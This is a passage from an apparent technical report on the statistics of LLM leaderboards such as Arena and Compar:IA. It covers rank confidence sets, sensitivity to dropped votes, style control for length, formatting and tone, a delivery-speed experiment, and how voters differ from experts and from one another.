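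2. Correct the p-values for the number of comparisons, and keep only the verdicts that survive.
3. Count. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

Suppose 45 models are equally good and a statistician tests one of them against the other 44, with a 2.5% risk of error each time. If the tests were independent, the chance of wrongly finding at least one difference would be 67%, and each such error removes a rank that belongs in the set. The tests aren't independent, because they all share the error in that model's score. This lowers the chance, but it stays well above 2.5%.

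Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's 1979 correction for multiple comparisons. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.025/44, the next below 0.025/43, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The threshold rises at each step because fewer comparisons remain.

They applied this to 45 models in a set of about 140,000 battles that Arena released in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 ranked second with 1,083 points, and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked seventh with 1,070. From the published margins, the 13-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.0056. That would be convincing if this were the only comparison. But when Holm's procedure reaches it, 38 models have already been found clearly worse than o3 and six comparisons remain, so the threshold is 0.025/6, or about 0.0042. The p-value is above that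 threshold, so Llama stays in the group that might be as good as o3, and o3's set of possible ranks runs from 2nd to 7th.

Only one of the 45 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a set of ranks with just one rank in it. It led by 44 points. In the middle of the table, the sets were up to 14 places wide.

The corrected sets were close to Arena's own rank spreads. They were identical for 23 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. Arena doesn't explicitly correct for many comparisons, but its overlap rule partly makes up for this because it is stricter than a single test needs to be. When two models have equal margins, their intervals separate only if the gap between their scores reaches 2.77 times its standard error, which is about the threshold in Holm's method when nine comparisons remain. In crowded parts of the table, where more than nine remain, Arena's spreads are too narrow. For example,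 Google's Gemma 3 27B had a spread from 14th to 24th and a corrected set from 11th to 24th.

Another way to get a range of ranks is the bootstrap, which redraws the votes at random many times, ranks the models each time and reports the range of results. Neuhof and Benjamini tested it in simulations where they knew the true ranks. When some models were exactly equal, the bootstrap ranges contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, against a target of at least 90%. The ranges from their own method did so 98% of the time. The bootstrap fails here because it redraws from the votes already cast, so a model that was lucky in those votes stays ahead in most of the redraws. Arena used to bootstrap the intervals for its scores. The company, then called LMArena, replaced this with a direct formula in its Arena-Rank package.

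The 95% guarantee applies to each model's set separately, so with 45 models, about two sets in the table could be wrong. This matters to anyone who looks up whichever model ranks first, since a model is more likely to rank first if chance raised its score. Avelar Menendez and colleagues also construct sets that hold for all the models at once. They simulate the errors in all the gaps together, record the largest error each time (in standard errors), and widen every interval enough to cover it 95% of the time.

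They also let each model's score vary with the kind of prompt, using ten of the models in the 140,000 battles and leaving out ties. For prompts with a single category tag, such as "Math" or "Creativity", they report a rank set for each of the ten models on each of ten tags. Two of these 100 sets contain a single rank. DeepSeek-R1 came first on problem solving, but its set ran from 1st to 8th. Some of this width arises because real prompts usually carry several tags, so scores for a prompt with just one are extrapolated. For a more realistic mix of tags describing complex coding tasks, Qwen-Max came second with a set from 1st to 3rd.

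Their older data set, with about 55,000 votes, shows how imprecise ranks can become where votes are sparse. They estimated how the ranks of five models change with the length of the prompt. For very short prompts, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first and the small open model Vicuna-7B clearly last. Above 1,127 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 800 words), every model's set of plausible ranks ran from 1st to 5th. This is probably because the estimate extended a straight line beyond most of the data, not because GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna-7B were equally good on long prompts.

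More votes will narrow the sets and eventually separate models whose difference nobody would notice. In a second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) recommend using an "indifference margin" to address this. The margin is the smallest gap worth caring about, and the test is whether the true gap exceeds the margin rather than zero. In their example, a multiple-choice knowledge test, they set the margin at two percentage points of accuracy. With a margin of 10 points on Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44-point lead in 2025 passes this test easily, but Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-point lead over Muse Wonder in November 2026 does not, because the interval for that gap starts at 4.

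### Dropping two votes

Another way to test a ranking is to see how few votes need to be removed to change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, using a public set of 57,477 Arena battles. They estimated how much each vote widened or narrowed the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Dropping two votes moved the top rank from the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo to the November 2023 preview. In a separate search, removing three votes swapped the fifth- and sixth-ranked models.

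The November preview had lost both of the battles that decided first place to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Huang and colleagues asked a newer AI model to judge the two battles, and it found both votes untypical of most users' preferences.

Removing two votes could swap the two leaders because their scores were so close. For a model with 5,000 votes against roughly equal opponents, removing one loss from a battle it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by about an eighth of a point. Two such removals add about a quarter of a point, while the margin of error on the score is nearly 10 points. The leaders must therefore have been a small fraction of a point apart, and they would already have counted as tied under any sensible interval. Huang and colleagues also searched for the most damaging votes, so dropping two votes at random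 would almost never have had this effect.

The percentages of votes that Huang and colleagues report are hard to compare across leaderboards, because the percentage needed to erase an equally well-supported lead falls as votes accumulate. Suppose two models have *n* votes each, and one's lead is just large enough for its confidence interval to exclude zero. Removing about 2.8√n well-chosen votes erases the lead. With 10,000 votes each, this is 280 votes, or 1.4% of the total. With a million votes each, it is 2,800, or 0.14%, so the larger leaderboard looks ten times as fragile even though the evidence for the lead is equally strong. Huang and colleagues found that MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 prepared questions, needed 92 of its 3,355 votes removed (2.74%) before the top model changed. They think the experts and the careful questions are likely reasons, but the small number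 of votes and the fact that MT-bench covers only six models could also explain much of it. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games also changed the top team, but this is not usually taken as evidence that basketball scores are unreliable.

The finding still shows that a surprising loss moves a score more than an expected one does. In the example above, losing a battle that the model had a 90% chance of winning counts 1.8 times as much as losing to an equal. Stray clicks in lopsided battles therefore affect scores more than their number suggests, and the margin does not account for any beyond those the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

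Ranking models by their intervals doesn't remove this problem. Huang and colleagues repeated their test with rankings that allow ties, and on some leaderboards the model alone in first place lost that status after they removed a small fraction of the votes. Any rule that turns a continuous gap into "ahead" or "tied" has a threshold, and some pairs of models will be very close to it.

### When the site chooses close matches

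The margins also depend on how the site picks the pairs, and educational testing offers a warning about this. Some examiners mark essays by comparative judgement. Teachers see two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into marks. To judge the quality of the marks, they compute a reliability coefficient:

reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores) / (variance of the scores)

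A value near 1 means that the differences between essays are large compared with the errors. Software can pair the essays at random, or adaptively by matching essays with similar provisional marks. Adaptive pairing seems efficient because an examiner learns very little from comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one.

When software pairs essays with similar marks, early luck can become permanent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the essays are equally good, so the true reliability is zero. Some essays win by chance in the first few rounds. If this lucky half beats the unlucky half in three out of four comparisons, the two halves end up 191 points apart on Arena's scale. The software then pairs lucky essays only with lucky ones and unlucky essays only with unlucky ones. Each essay now wins about half its comparisons, which is consistent with its mark, and the error remains because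 the software never compares the two halves again.

If the software calculates each essay's error only from its number of comparisons, the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the false gap of 191 points remains. The coefficient therefore rises from about 0.64 after 24 comparisons per essay to about 0.88 after 100, which would be considered excellent for an exam. With random pairing, essays from the two halves would have continued to be compared with each other, the gap would have closed and the coefficient would have dropped towards zero.

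Arena shares some of these conditions, since LMSYS designed it to favour battles with uncertain outcomes, but the damage is smaller for three reasons. A model on Arena gets thousands of votes, compared with a few dozen for an essay, so luck in the first hundred soon has little effect, provided that models of different strength keep meeting. Arena also weights votes to counteract its preference for close matches, though this makes the scores noisier when there are few votes between models of very different strength. Finally, the margin of error in the essay example is too small because it leaves out how few comparisons link the two halves. A margin calculated from the full record of who met whom would be wide.

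The reliability coefficient would be misleading on Arena even without adaptive pairing. Across the 45 models from 2025, the scores have a standard deviation of about 55 points and a typical standard error of about 4, so the coefficient is above 0.99. Yet the votes determined the exact rank of only one model. The coefficient is high because the table includes models more than 200 points apart, and it would be much lower for a group of models with similar scores. For the twenty places between 10th and 30th in November 2026, it would be about 0.78, assuming evenly spaced scores and margins of ±5.

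Adaptive pairing could still distort the gaps between distant models. If the site rarely shows a 2026 model against a 2024 one, the gap between them is estimated through a long chain of matches between models with similar scores, and a small bias at each step would add up. Arena could measure this by setting aside a small share of battles for randomly drawn pairs, fitting scores to those votes alone, and comparing the resulting gaps with those in its usual scores.

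## How length, formatting and tone affect votes

Collecting more votes doesn't remove voters' general preference for long, tidy answers, like the wrong one that won in the Mont Blanc example. Arena tries to correct for this preference with style control, which estimates how much length and formatting help an answer and removes that effect from the scores.

### How style control works

Style control dates from August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* opens by asking why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. To find out, LMSYS counted four things in every answer: its length in tokens, its headers, its bold passages and its list items. For each feature it then worked out the proportional difference between the two answers in a battle:

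d = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

The division matters because 20 extra tokens are obvious in a short answer and invisible in a long one. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give d = 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02. LMSYS rescaled each d so that one unit equals one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of the difference across all battles. If z stands for the rescaled difference, the extended Bradley–Terry model is

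ln(odds that A beats B) = (a − b) × ln(10)/400 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here a and b are the models' scores, and each γ (gamma) is the coefficient for one feature, which is the same for every model. The maximum likelihood search finds the scores and coefficients together. If every γ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary model.

LMSYS estimated a γ of 0.249 for length, which means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% better odds of winning than the scores alone imply. This is equivalent to a 43-point lead. Suppose B's answers usually run one standard deviation longer than A's, and B wins 56% of their battles. The ordinary rating model puts B 43 points ahead, but the model with style control rates them equally because length accounts for all of B's extra wins.

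The evidence for γ comes from differences between battles. A model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, and if B beats A more often when B happens to write more, the coefficient for length goes up.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, so the November 2026 scores in the sections above are presumably adjusted for style. If so, a 100-point gap means a 64% win rate when the two answers match in length and formatting. The higher-scoring model should win more often than that if it tends to write longer answers than its opponent, and less often if it tends to write shorter ones.

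### What moved in 2024

OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model stayed in first place when style control was turned on, but many of the models below it changed rank. GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet climbed from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS also reported a substantial rise for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but its table shows that model staying 6th overall and rising one place on hard prompts.

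Length had a far larger coefficient (0.249) than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019). When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Long answers contain more lists and more bold text, so each feature can stand in for the others, and its coefficient depends on which others are in the formula.

Arena has since used the same method to correct for other effects. In May 2026, after it began turning some ordinary chats into battles, it noticed that visitors in those battles favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that it added a term to the formula for each effect. Few people would object to correcting for position, since an answer's place on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, but correcting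 for length is more contentious because some questions deserve long answers. Arena has also found that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and in August 2025 it returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model.

### What French voters reward

The most detailed study of these effects, by Zilinskas and colleagues, uses votes from Compar:IA. They started from 137,293 decisive French votes and fitted scores for 116 models. Visitors can keep chatting after they vote, and did so in 11% of these battles, so the researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood when the visitor voted. They counted emoji, code blocks, headers, lists and bold text, then added length and several measures of language, such as readability and vocabulary.

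The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The figures control for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
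| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

A 19.0% increase in the odds equals 30 points, or a 54.3% win rate between two otherwise equal models. With everything in the formula, bold text adds 18 points. The estimates shrink from left to right because of the same overlap that LMSYS ran into, so none of the columns gives the separate contribution of bold text or headers.

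The estimated effect of length also depends on which other measures are included. Length had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues added it to formatting alone, and its coefficient fell only when they added the language measures. One of those, the number of different words divided by the total, automatically drops as a text gets longer, so it accounts for part of the effect previously attributed to length. Extra length also matters less in longer answers. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones.

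Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, a measure that hardly depends on length. It kept most of its association with votes when the researchers excluded common function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words, a rough way to remove names (+13.3%). But an answer's vocabulary can be varied because the answer is specific and uses exact terms where a vaguer one repeats itself. Controlling for vocabulary is therefore harder to defend than controlling for bold text.

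None of these features predicts a single vote well. The statistical model that included formatting correctly classified 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and the full model 64.2%. But controlling for these features changed the rankings a lot. With formatting controlled, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 15th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Under the full control, 36 of the 116 models moved ten or more places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places, and GPT-5.3 gained 43. Heavy formatting shifts a model's chance of winning slightly in the same direction in nearly every battle, and where many models have similar scores, a change of 20 or 30 points moves a model many places.

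Compar:IA's public leaderboard has a switch for its own version of the control. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right when the two can differ this much.

### Follow-up questions

Bold text was associated with a much smaller advantage when visitors had asked a follow-up question before voting. In the 89% of battles that ended after one exchange, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% better odds of winning, compared with 7.4% after two or more exchanges. When the formula also included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

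One possible explanation is that bold type helps readers find the main points quickly, which matters less once they have seen how each model handles a correction or keeps track of the conversation. A meta-analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, which Zilinskas and colleagues cite, partly supports this. It found that headings and emphasis help people learn, but it found no sign that the benefit depends on how much the learner already knows, which is the closest anyone had come to testing their hypothesis. Visitors also choose whether to continue, and those who do may be more careful readers or have harder questions. In that case, a second exchange would not itself weaken the effect of bold text.

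If the pattern holds on Arena, it matters there too, because most of its early conversations ended after one exchange.

These effects also vary by subject and task. The increase in odds associated with bold text ranged from 15% on education to 64% on politics and government, though the estimates for smaller subjects have wide intervals. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds when the visitor wanted code and 6.1% lower odds when they wanted a piece of writing. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that Arena's voters differ mainly in their preferences for readability, wordiness, tone and formatting. A single coefficient for each feature averages over all these differences, so it will be too large for some battles and too small for others.

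### Estimates from other arenas

RSI Arena was an experiment in September and October 2026 in which ten AI agents each tuned the same NVIDIA base model. After each of two rounds of tuning, the organisers ran a small arena where people voted on the results. They used Arena's four style features and rescaled them the same way, so the coefficients can be compared. The table gives the coefficients in points per standard deviation, with 95% intervals where the researchers published them.

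| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) |
| List items | 5 | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) |
| Headers | 4 | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) |
| Bold text | 3 | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) |

Bold text added 39 points in the first round and none in the second, while the effect of length more than doubled. Much of this change is noise, because there were 795 votes in one round and 1,096 in the other, and the fit divides the effect among features that occur together. The combined effect was steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features gained 118 points in the first round and 126 in the second. Arena's 2024 total was 56 points, although a standard deviation there may represent a different amount of text.

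In the first round of RSI Arena, NVIDIA's own tuned version of the base model led the leaderboard, 21 points ahead of the best agent-made model. Style control cut that lead to one point.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran another arena inside its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. OpenAI's o3 often omitted the codes that a chat window turns into headings and bold type, and Scale AI displayed those answers unchanged. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. Missing formatting has little to do with o3's ability to solve problems, so the adjusted rank is probably the better guide to capability here.

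### Bias or signal

The o3 case is unusually clear. In most cases, well-presented answers could win because presentation sways voters regardless of content, and style control then removes a bias. But they could also win because better models also write better-organised answers, and style control then penalises those models for a by-product of their quality.

Votes can't separate these explanations, because a program can count bold passages but has no count of substance. What it estimates is a sum:

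estimated γ = effect of formatting on voters + extra substance that comes with formatting

The second term is how much better an answer with one standard deviation more formatting tends to be, in log-odds of winning. Compar:IA's 19.0% for bold text corresponds to an estimated γ of 0.174. Visitors could produce that estimate by responding only to bold type, by ignoring it completely if answers with more of it are better by 0.174, or through any mixture of the two. All these cases predict the same votes, so a larger sample would estimate the sum of the two terms more precisely but would not show how much each contributes.

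Giving each model its own score doesn't solve the problem, because the score captures only what stays the same across a model's responses. A model that misreads a question or declines to answer it may reply with two unformatted sentences and lose. The visitor voted against the reply because it didn't answer the question, but the vote still raises the coefficients for length and bold text.

Zilinskas and colleagues ran three checks on their own data, and the results fit either explanation. Models that use more bold text, lists and headers have higher raw scores (a correlation of 0.60). Bold text had its strongest association among the lowest-rated models (+20.3%, against +13.5% among the highest), but the votes themselves determine which models are rated low. The models that format most also lose most from the adjustment (a correlation of −0.98), but this shows only that the arithmetic works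 as intended. Comparisons with tests that have right answers, covered in a later section, don't show which explanation is correct either.

RSI Arena shows how hard it is to separate the effect of length from that of better answers. After style control, the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had tuned trailed NVIDIA's version by 207 points in the first round and by 35 in the second. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 between rounds. If the control removed the whole benefit of length, most of the gain must have come from better answers. That is plausible, since 61 tokens is about three sentences and leaves out a lot. But a single length coefficient, fitted to typical differences, may understate the benefit of an eightfold increase.

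The right adjustment also depends on what the score is for. If the goal is to learn which model people prefer, there is no reason to adjust, because a liking for clear headings is a preference like any other. Learning which model is more capable would call for subtracting only the first term of the sum, but style control subtracts both.

### The same words, delivered differently

An experiment can separate the two terms by randomly varying the presentation while keeping the words the same. Compar:IA ran one by accident. In March 2026, to save money, it began storing models' answers to opening prompts. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly showed either a fresh answer as the model wrote it or a stored one from the same model. The designers wanted stored text to appear at a natural pace too, but a fault shortened the delays. The median stored answer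 arrived in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh one.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found that visitors were much less likely to vote for answers that appeared instantly. Stored answers, which were shown this way, won 22% of the 474 decisive votes against fresh ones. Among answers to the same prompt, instant delivery cut the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4. For the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms, the same texts won 57% of those votes when they unfolded on screen and 29% when they appeared at once.

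Visitors can tick reasons for their vote, and the reasons they gave were about substance. They were 21 percentage points less likely to call an instant answer complete, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. The pattern was similar for identical texts.

A 22% win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 220 points. On Arena's table of November 2026, 45 points separated the first model from the thirtieth. This comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because ten prompts accounted for 62% of the answers in the draw, and many were questions like the capital of France, where the two answers hardly differ in substance. But the penalty was larger for long answers. It was 19 percentage points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 when they averaged over 1,500. This is good evidence that voters' verdicts, including their verdicts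 on accuracy, can shift a lot for reasons unrelated to the text, but it does not measure how much bold type or length affects votes.

Scale AI added loading time to its ranking formula because slower answers won more often on its site, and the company suggested that people might take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. This change alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th. The same study by Chen and colleagues could test whether waiting itself earns votes, because congestion at the companies serving the models slowed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Across 324,029 conversations, these delays brought no detectable gain, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for a doubling of the wait. If the same is true of Scale AI's users, controlling for loading time removes some of the difference in quality between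 models, because models that reason for longer are slower and often give better answers to harder prompts.

### Confidence, warmth and cheerfulness

In April 2025, Arena added emoji and sentiment to its style features, using a Google model to sort replies into five tones from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributed to visitors who enjoy the replies to prompts like "Roast me".

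Adjusting for tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their exuberance, and raised Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly. The win rates are raw comparisons, so they mix the effect of tone with the strength of the models that use it. They also have the same weakness as the length coefficient, because Arena's description of a negative tone includes "slightly dismissive" replies, and some of those are probably refusals, which would lose in any tone.

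A confident tone can make answers seem more accurate than they are. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness and complexity of models' answers and had crowd workers and experts check them for errors. The crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought the least assertive answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the experts found fewer. The experts also found fewer errors in the more complex answers, a difference the crowd workers did not notice. But the answers also differed in content. The less assertive ones were often shorter, which left less room for errors.

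In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers seldom checked facts, and they scored answers with factual errors about the same as other answers. Experts checked more, but imperfectly. There is little reason to expect voters to do better today.

Friendliness by itself may not affect votes much. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in ratings of naturalness (5.12 against 4.92), helpfulness (6.16 against 5.98) or likeability (3.79 against 3.94). But each participant rated only one chatbot, and a difference in warmth is much easier to notice when two answers appear side by side, as they do on Arena.

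### The missing experiment on formatting

Nobody in this literature has yet run an experiment on bold type and length like the one Compar:IA's storage system made possible for delivery. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to randomised trials of length and formatting, and in September 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one. The materials would not be hard to make. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check chatbots' answers, a chatbot wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then rewrote both in a warmer style, so that tone and accuracy varied separately across the four versions. An arena could more simply strip the bold type from one randomly chosen answer in each battle.

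The trial would not need many votes either. Between models of equal strength, the margin formulas in the previous section give about 944,000 / gap² decisive votes for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where the gap is the effect in points. If removing bold type lowers an answer's rating by 30 points, the trial needs around 1,050 votes. If it lowers the rating by 18 points, the trial needs about 2,900, fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon alone had collected by late November 2026.

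## How voters differ and how their standards change

The effects of length, formatting and delivery are averages over all voters. Voters disagree with experts, with one another and sometimes with their own earlier choices, and a leaderboard reduces these disagreements to one score per model.

### Crowd and experts

For Arena's founding paper, LMSYS compared the crowd's votes with experts' votes on 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who judged the battles without seeing the models' names, looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each.

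GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever judged them, which helps make the agreement rates look high. LMSYS took the rates as a sign that the votes were of decent quality, but two judges who both usually choose GPT-4 Turbo will often agree even if their choices have nothing else in common. The "chance" columns below give the agreement that the judges' win rates alone would produce.

| Judges | Llama battles: agreed | Chance | GPT-3.5 battles: agreed | Chance |
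|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

The crowd's results ranged from slightly below chance to 12 percentage points above it. The two experts were 11 points above chance on one set of battles and 4 points above it on the other. These results are good evidence that the crowd and the experts agree on which model is better, but much weaker evidence that they agree on which answer is better.

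The crowd also saw smaller differences between the models. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama, which corresponds to a gap of 254 points. It won 89% of one expert's votes and 87% of the other's, which correspond to gaps of 370 and 329 points. LMSYS thought that most of the shortfall in agreement came from crowd voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, which makes strong models look closer to weak ones.

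*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two paid crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. In the 2,885 cases where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

The crowd and the experts put the six models in the same order, but Jha argues that this is weak reassurance. Switching from crowd to experts typically shifted a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, or about 13 points of score, and most of the gaps between the six models were wider than that. Jha calculates that with 20 models spread over the same range, the switch would almost certainly reorder at least two. Chance alone would produce shifts of about one percentage point with this many comparisons, so the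 lasting difference between the groups is probably a little smaller than 1.9 points. But in Arena's November 2026 table, a gap of even 10 points of score spanned about ten places among the models ranked 10th to 30th.

Some disagreement comes from individual voters being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. People would repeat their choices at that rate if they picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. In that case, even someone who knew their tastes perfectly would predict only 80% of their votes.

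Voters who agree with each other can still disagree with experts. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), each crowd worker's ratings of a set of summaries correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four workers' ratings, but the crowd's overall ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the experts'.

### One ranking per person

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, fitted a separate ranking of models for each of 115 active Arena voters and compared it with the ranking from everyone's votes. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo. Because 57% of the voters had a Bradley–Terry correlation below 0.1, the researchers concluded that a single leaderboard is misleading for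 most people.

But each voter cast few votes. The data cover 20 models, and the voters had at least 25 battles each and asked 59 different questions on average. A voter with 59 battles sees each model about six times, and a voter with 25 sees each one two or three times. With so few votes, the voters' rankings would differ a lot even if all 115 people had the same taste.

The standard error of a score, 347/√n points, and the spread of the models' true scores together give a rough estimate of how much noise affects the ranking. The votes are from 2023, and the models that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists from that period range from GPT-4 to weak open models such as Dolly 12B, so a standard deviation of 110 points is a reasonable assumption. Reliability is then 110² / (110² + error²), where error is the standard error. Its square root is the correlation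 between the noisy ranking and a noise-free one, a rule that *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies to survey answers.

| Battles by one voter | Appearances per model | Standard error | Reliability | Correlation if all voters were identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (the minimum) | 2.5 | 219 points | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 59 (the average) | 5.9 | 143 points | 0.37 | 0.61 |
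| 380 (the maximum) | 38 | 56 points | 0.79 | 0.89 |

A few very active voters pull up the average of 59 battles, so most people had fewer. The formula's estimate is also slightly too high, because it ignores the uncertainty in the opponents' scores. Identical voters would therefore average a correlation of 0.5 or slightly more, and the 0.43 found with Elo isn't far below that. Dividing 0.43 by 0.5 or 0.55 suggests that a typical voter's true ranking correlates with the overall one at about 0.8. Tastes do seem to differ, but much less than the headline figures imply.

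Bradley–Terry gives a figure of 0.04 and Elo gives 0.43 from the same votes, so taste can't explain the low Bradley–Terry figure. Noise can't explain it either, because identical voters should score about 0.5. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths towards the aggregate. But a voter's Elo ratings start with every model at 1,000 and use only that person's votes, so nothing pulls them towards the aggregate.

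The per-voter fitting is a more likely cause. A model that appears in only two or three of a voter's battles will often have won or lost all of them, and then no finite score fits its record best. The order of such models depends on how the software handles them. The correlation should still be positive, because models that win every battle are mostly strong, so the fits may also have another problem.

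Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlation differed from zero, which doesn't show whether voters' tastes differ. A simulation could check this by giving every simulated voter the overall scores, drawing votes on the pairs that each real voter saw, and running the same code. If these identical voters also had an average correlation near 0.04, the published figure would be no evidence about taste.

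They did find that a voter's topics and writing style help predict that voter's ranking of models. Using these cut the prediction error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they measured this on only 18 voters and had chosen the predictor's design by its error on the same 18.

People with the same taste can also get different rankings because they ask different questions. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) scores responses by how much an average user would like them and splits the variation in those scores by source. The prompt accounts for 44%, the model's general quality for 7.4%, its particular strength or weakness on that prompt for 24%, and differences between repeated responses from the same model for 25%. Both models in a battle answer the same prompt, so the prompt's 44% cancels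 out. The model's general quality accounts for only about 13% of the rest.

### What one score averages over

Groups of voters differ in which models they like. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared models' ranks within demographic groups with their overall ranks, and reported average differences of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did better among older people. Ranks within a group are based on fewer votes, so some of these differences will be due to chance.

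A single score averages over groups of voters with different preferences, so it depends on each group's share of the votes. Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B by 100 rating points, so A wins 64% of their votes. Everyone else prefers B by 50 points, so A wins 43% of theirs.

| Programmers' share of votes | A's overall win rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51.3% | A leads by 9 points |
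| 30% | 49.2% | B leads by 6 points |

A shift of ten percentage points in the mix of voters reversed the order of the two models and moved the gap between them by 15 points, even though no voter changed their mind and neither model changed.

The mix of languages on Arena has changed. English accounted for 77% of the conversations the site had collected by January 2024. In their paper modelling the visitor's decision, Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes, 92% of them from 2024, and found an English share of 57%. The two figures may rest on slightly different ways of detecting language, but the gap is large.

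Differences in taste might also explain the lopsided votes between near-copies. If some visitors like long answers and others like short ones, their votes partly cancel when two models differ in length, but not when two versions of one model write equally long answers. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data can't distinguish this explanation from one based on the similarity of the answers themselves.

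### Asking the same person again

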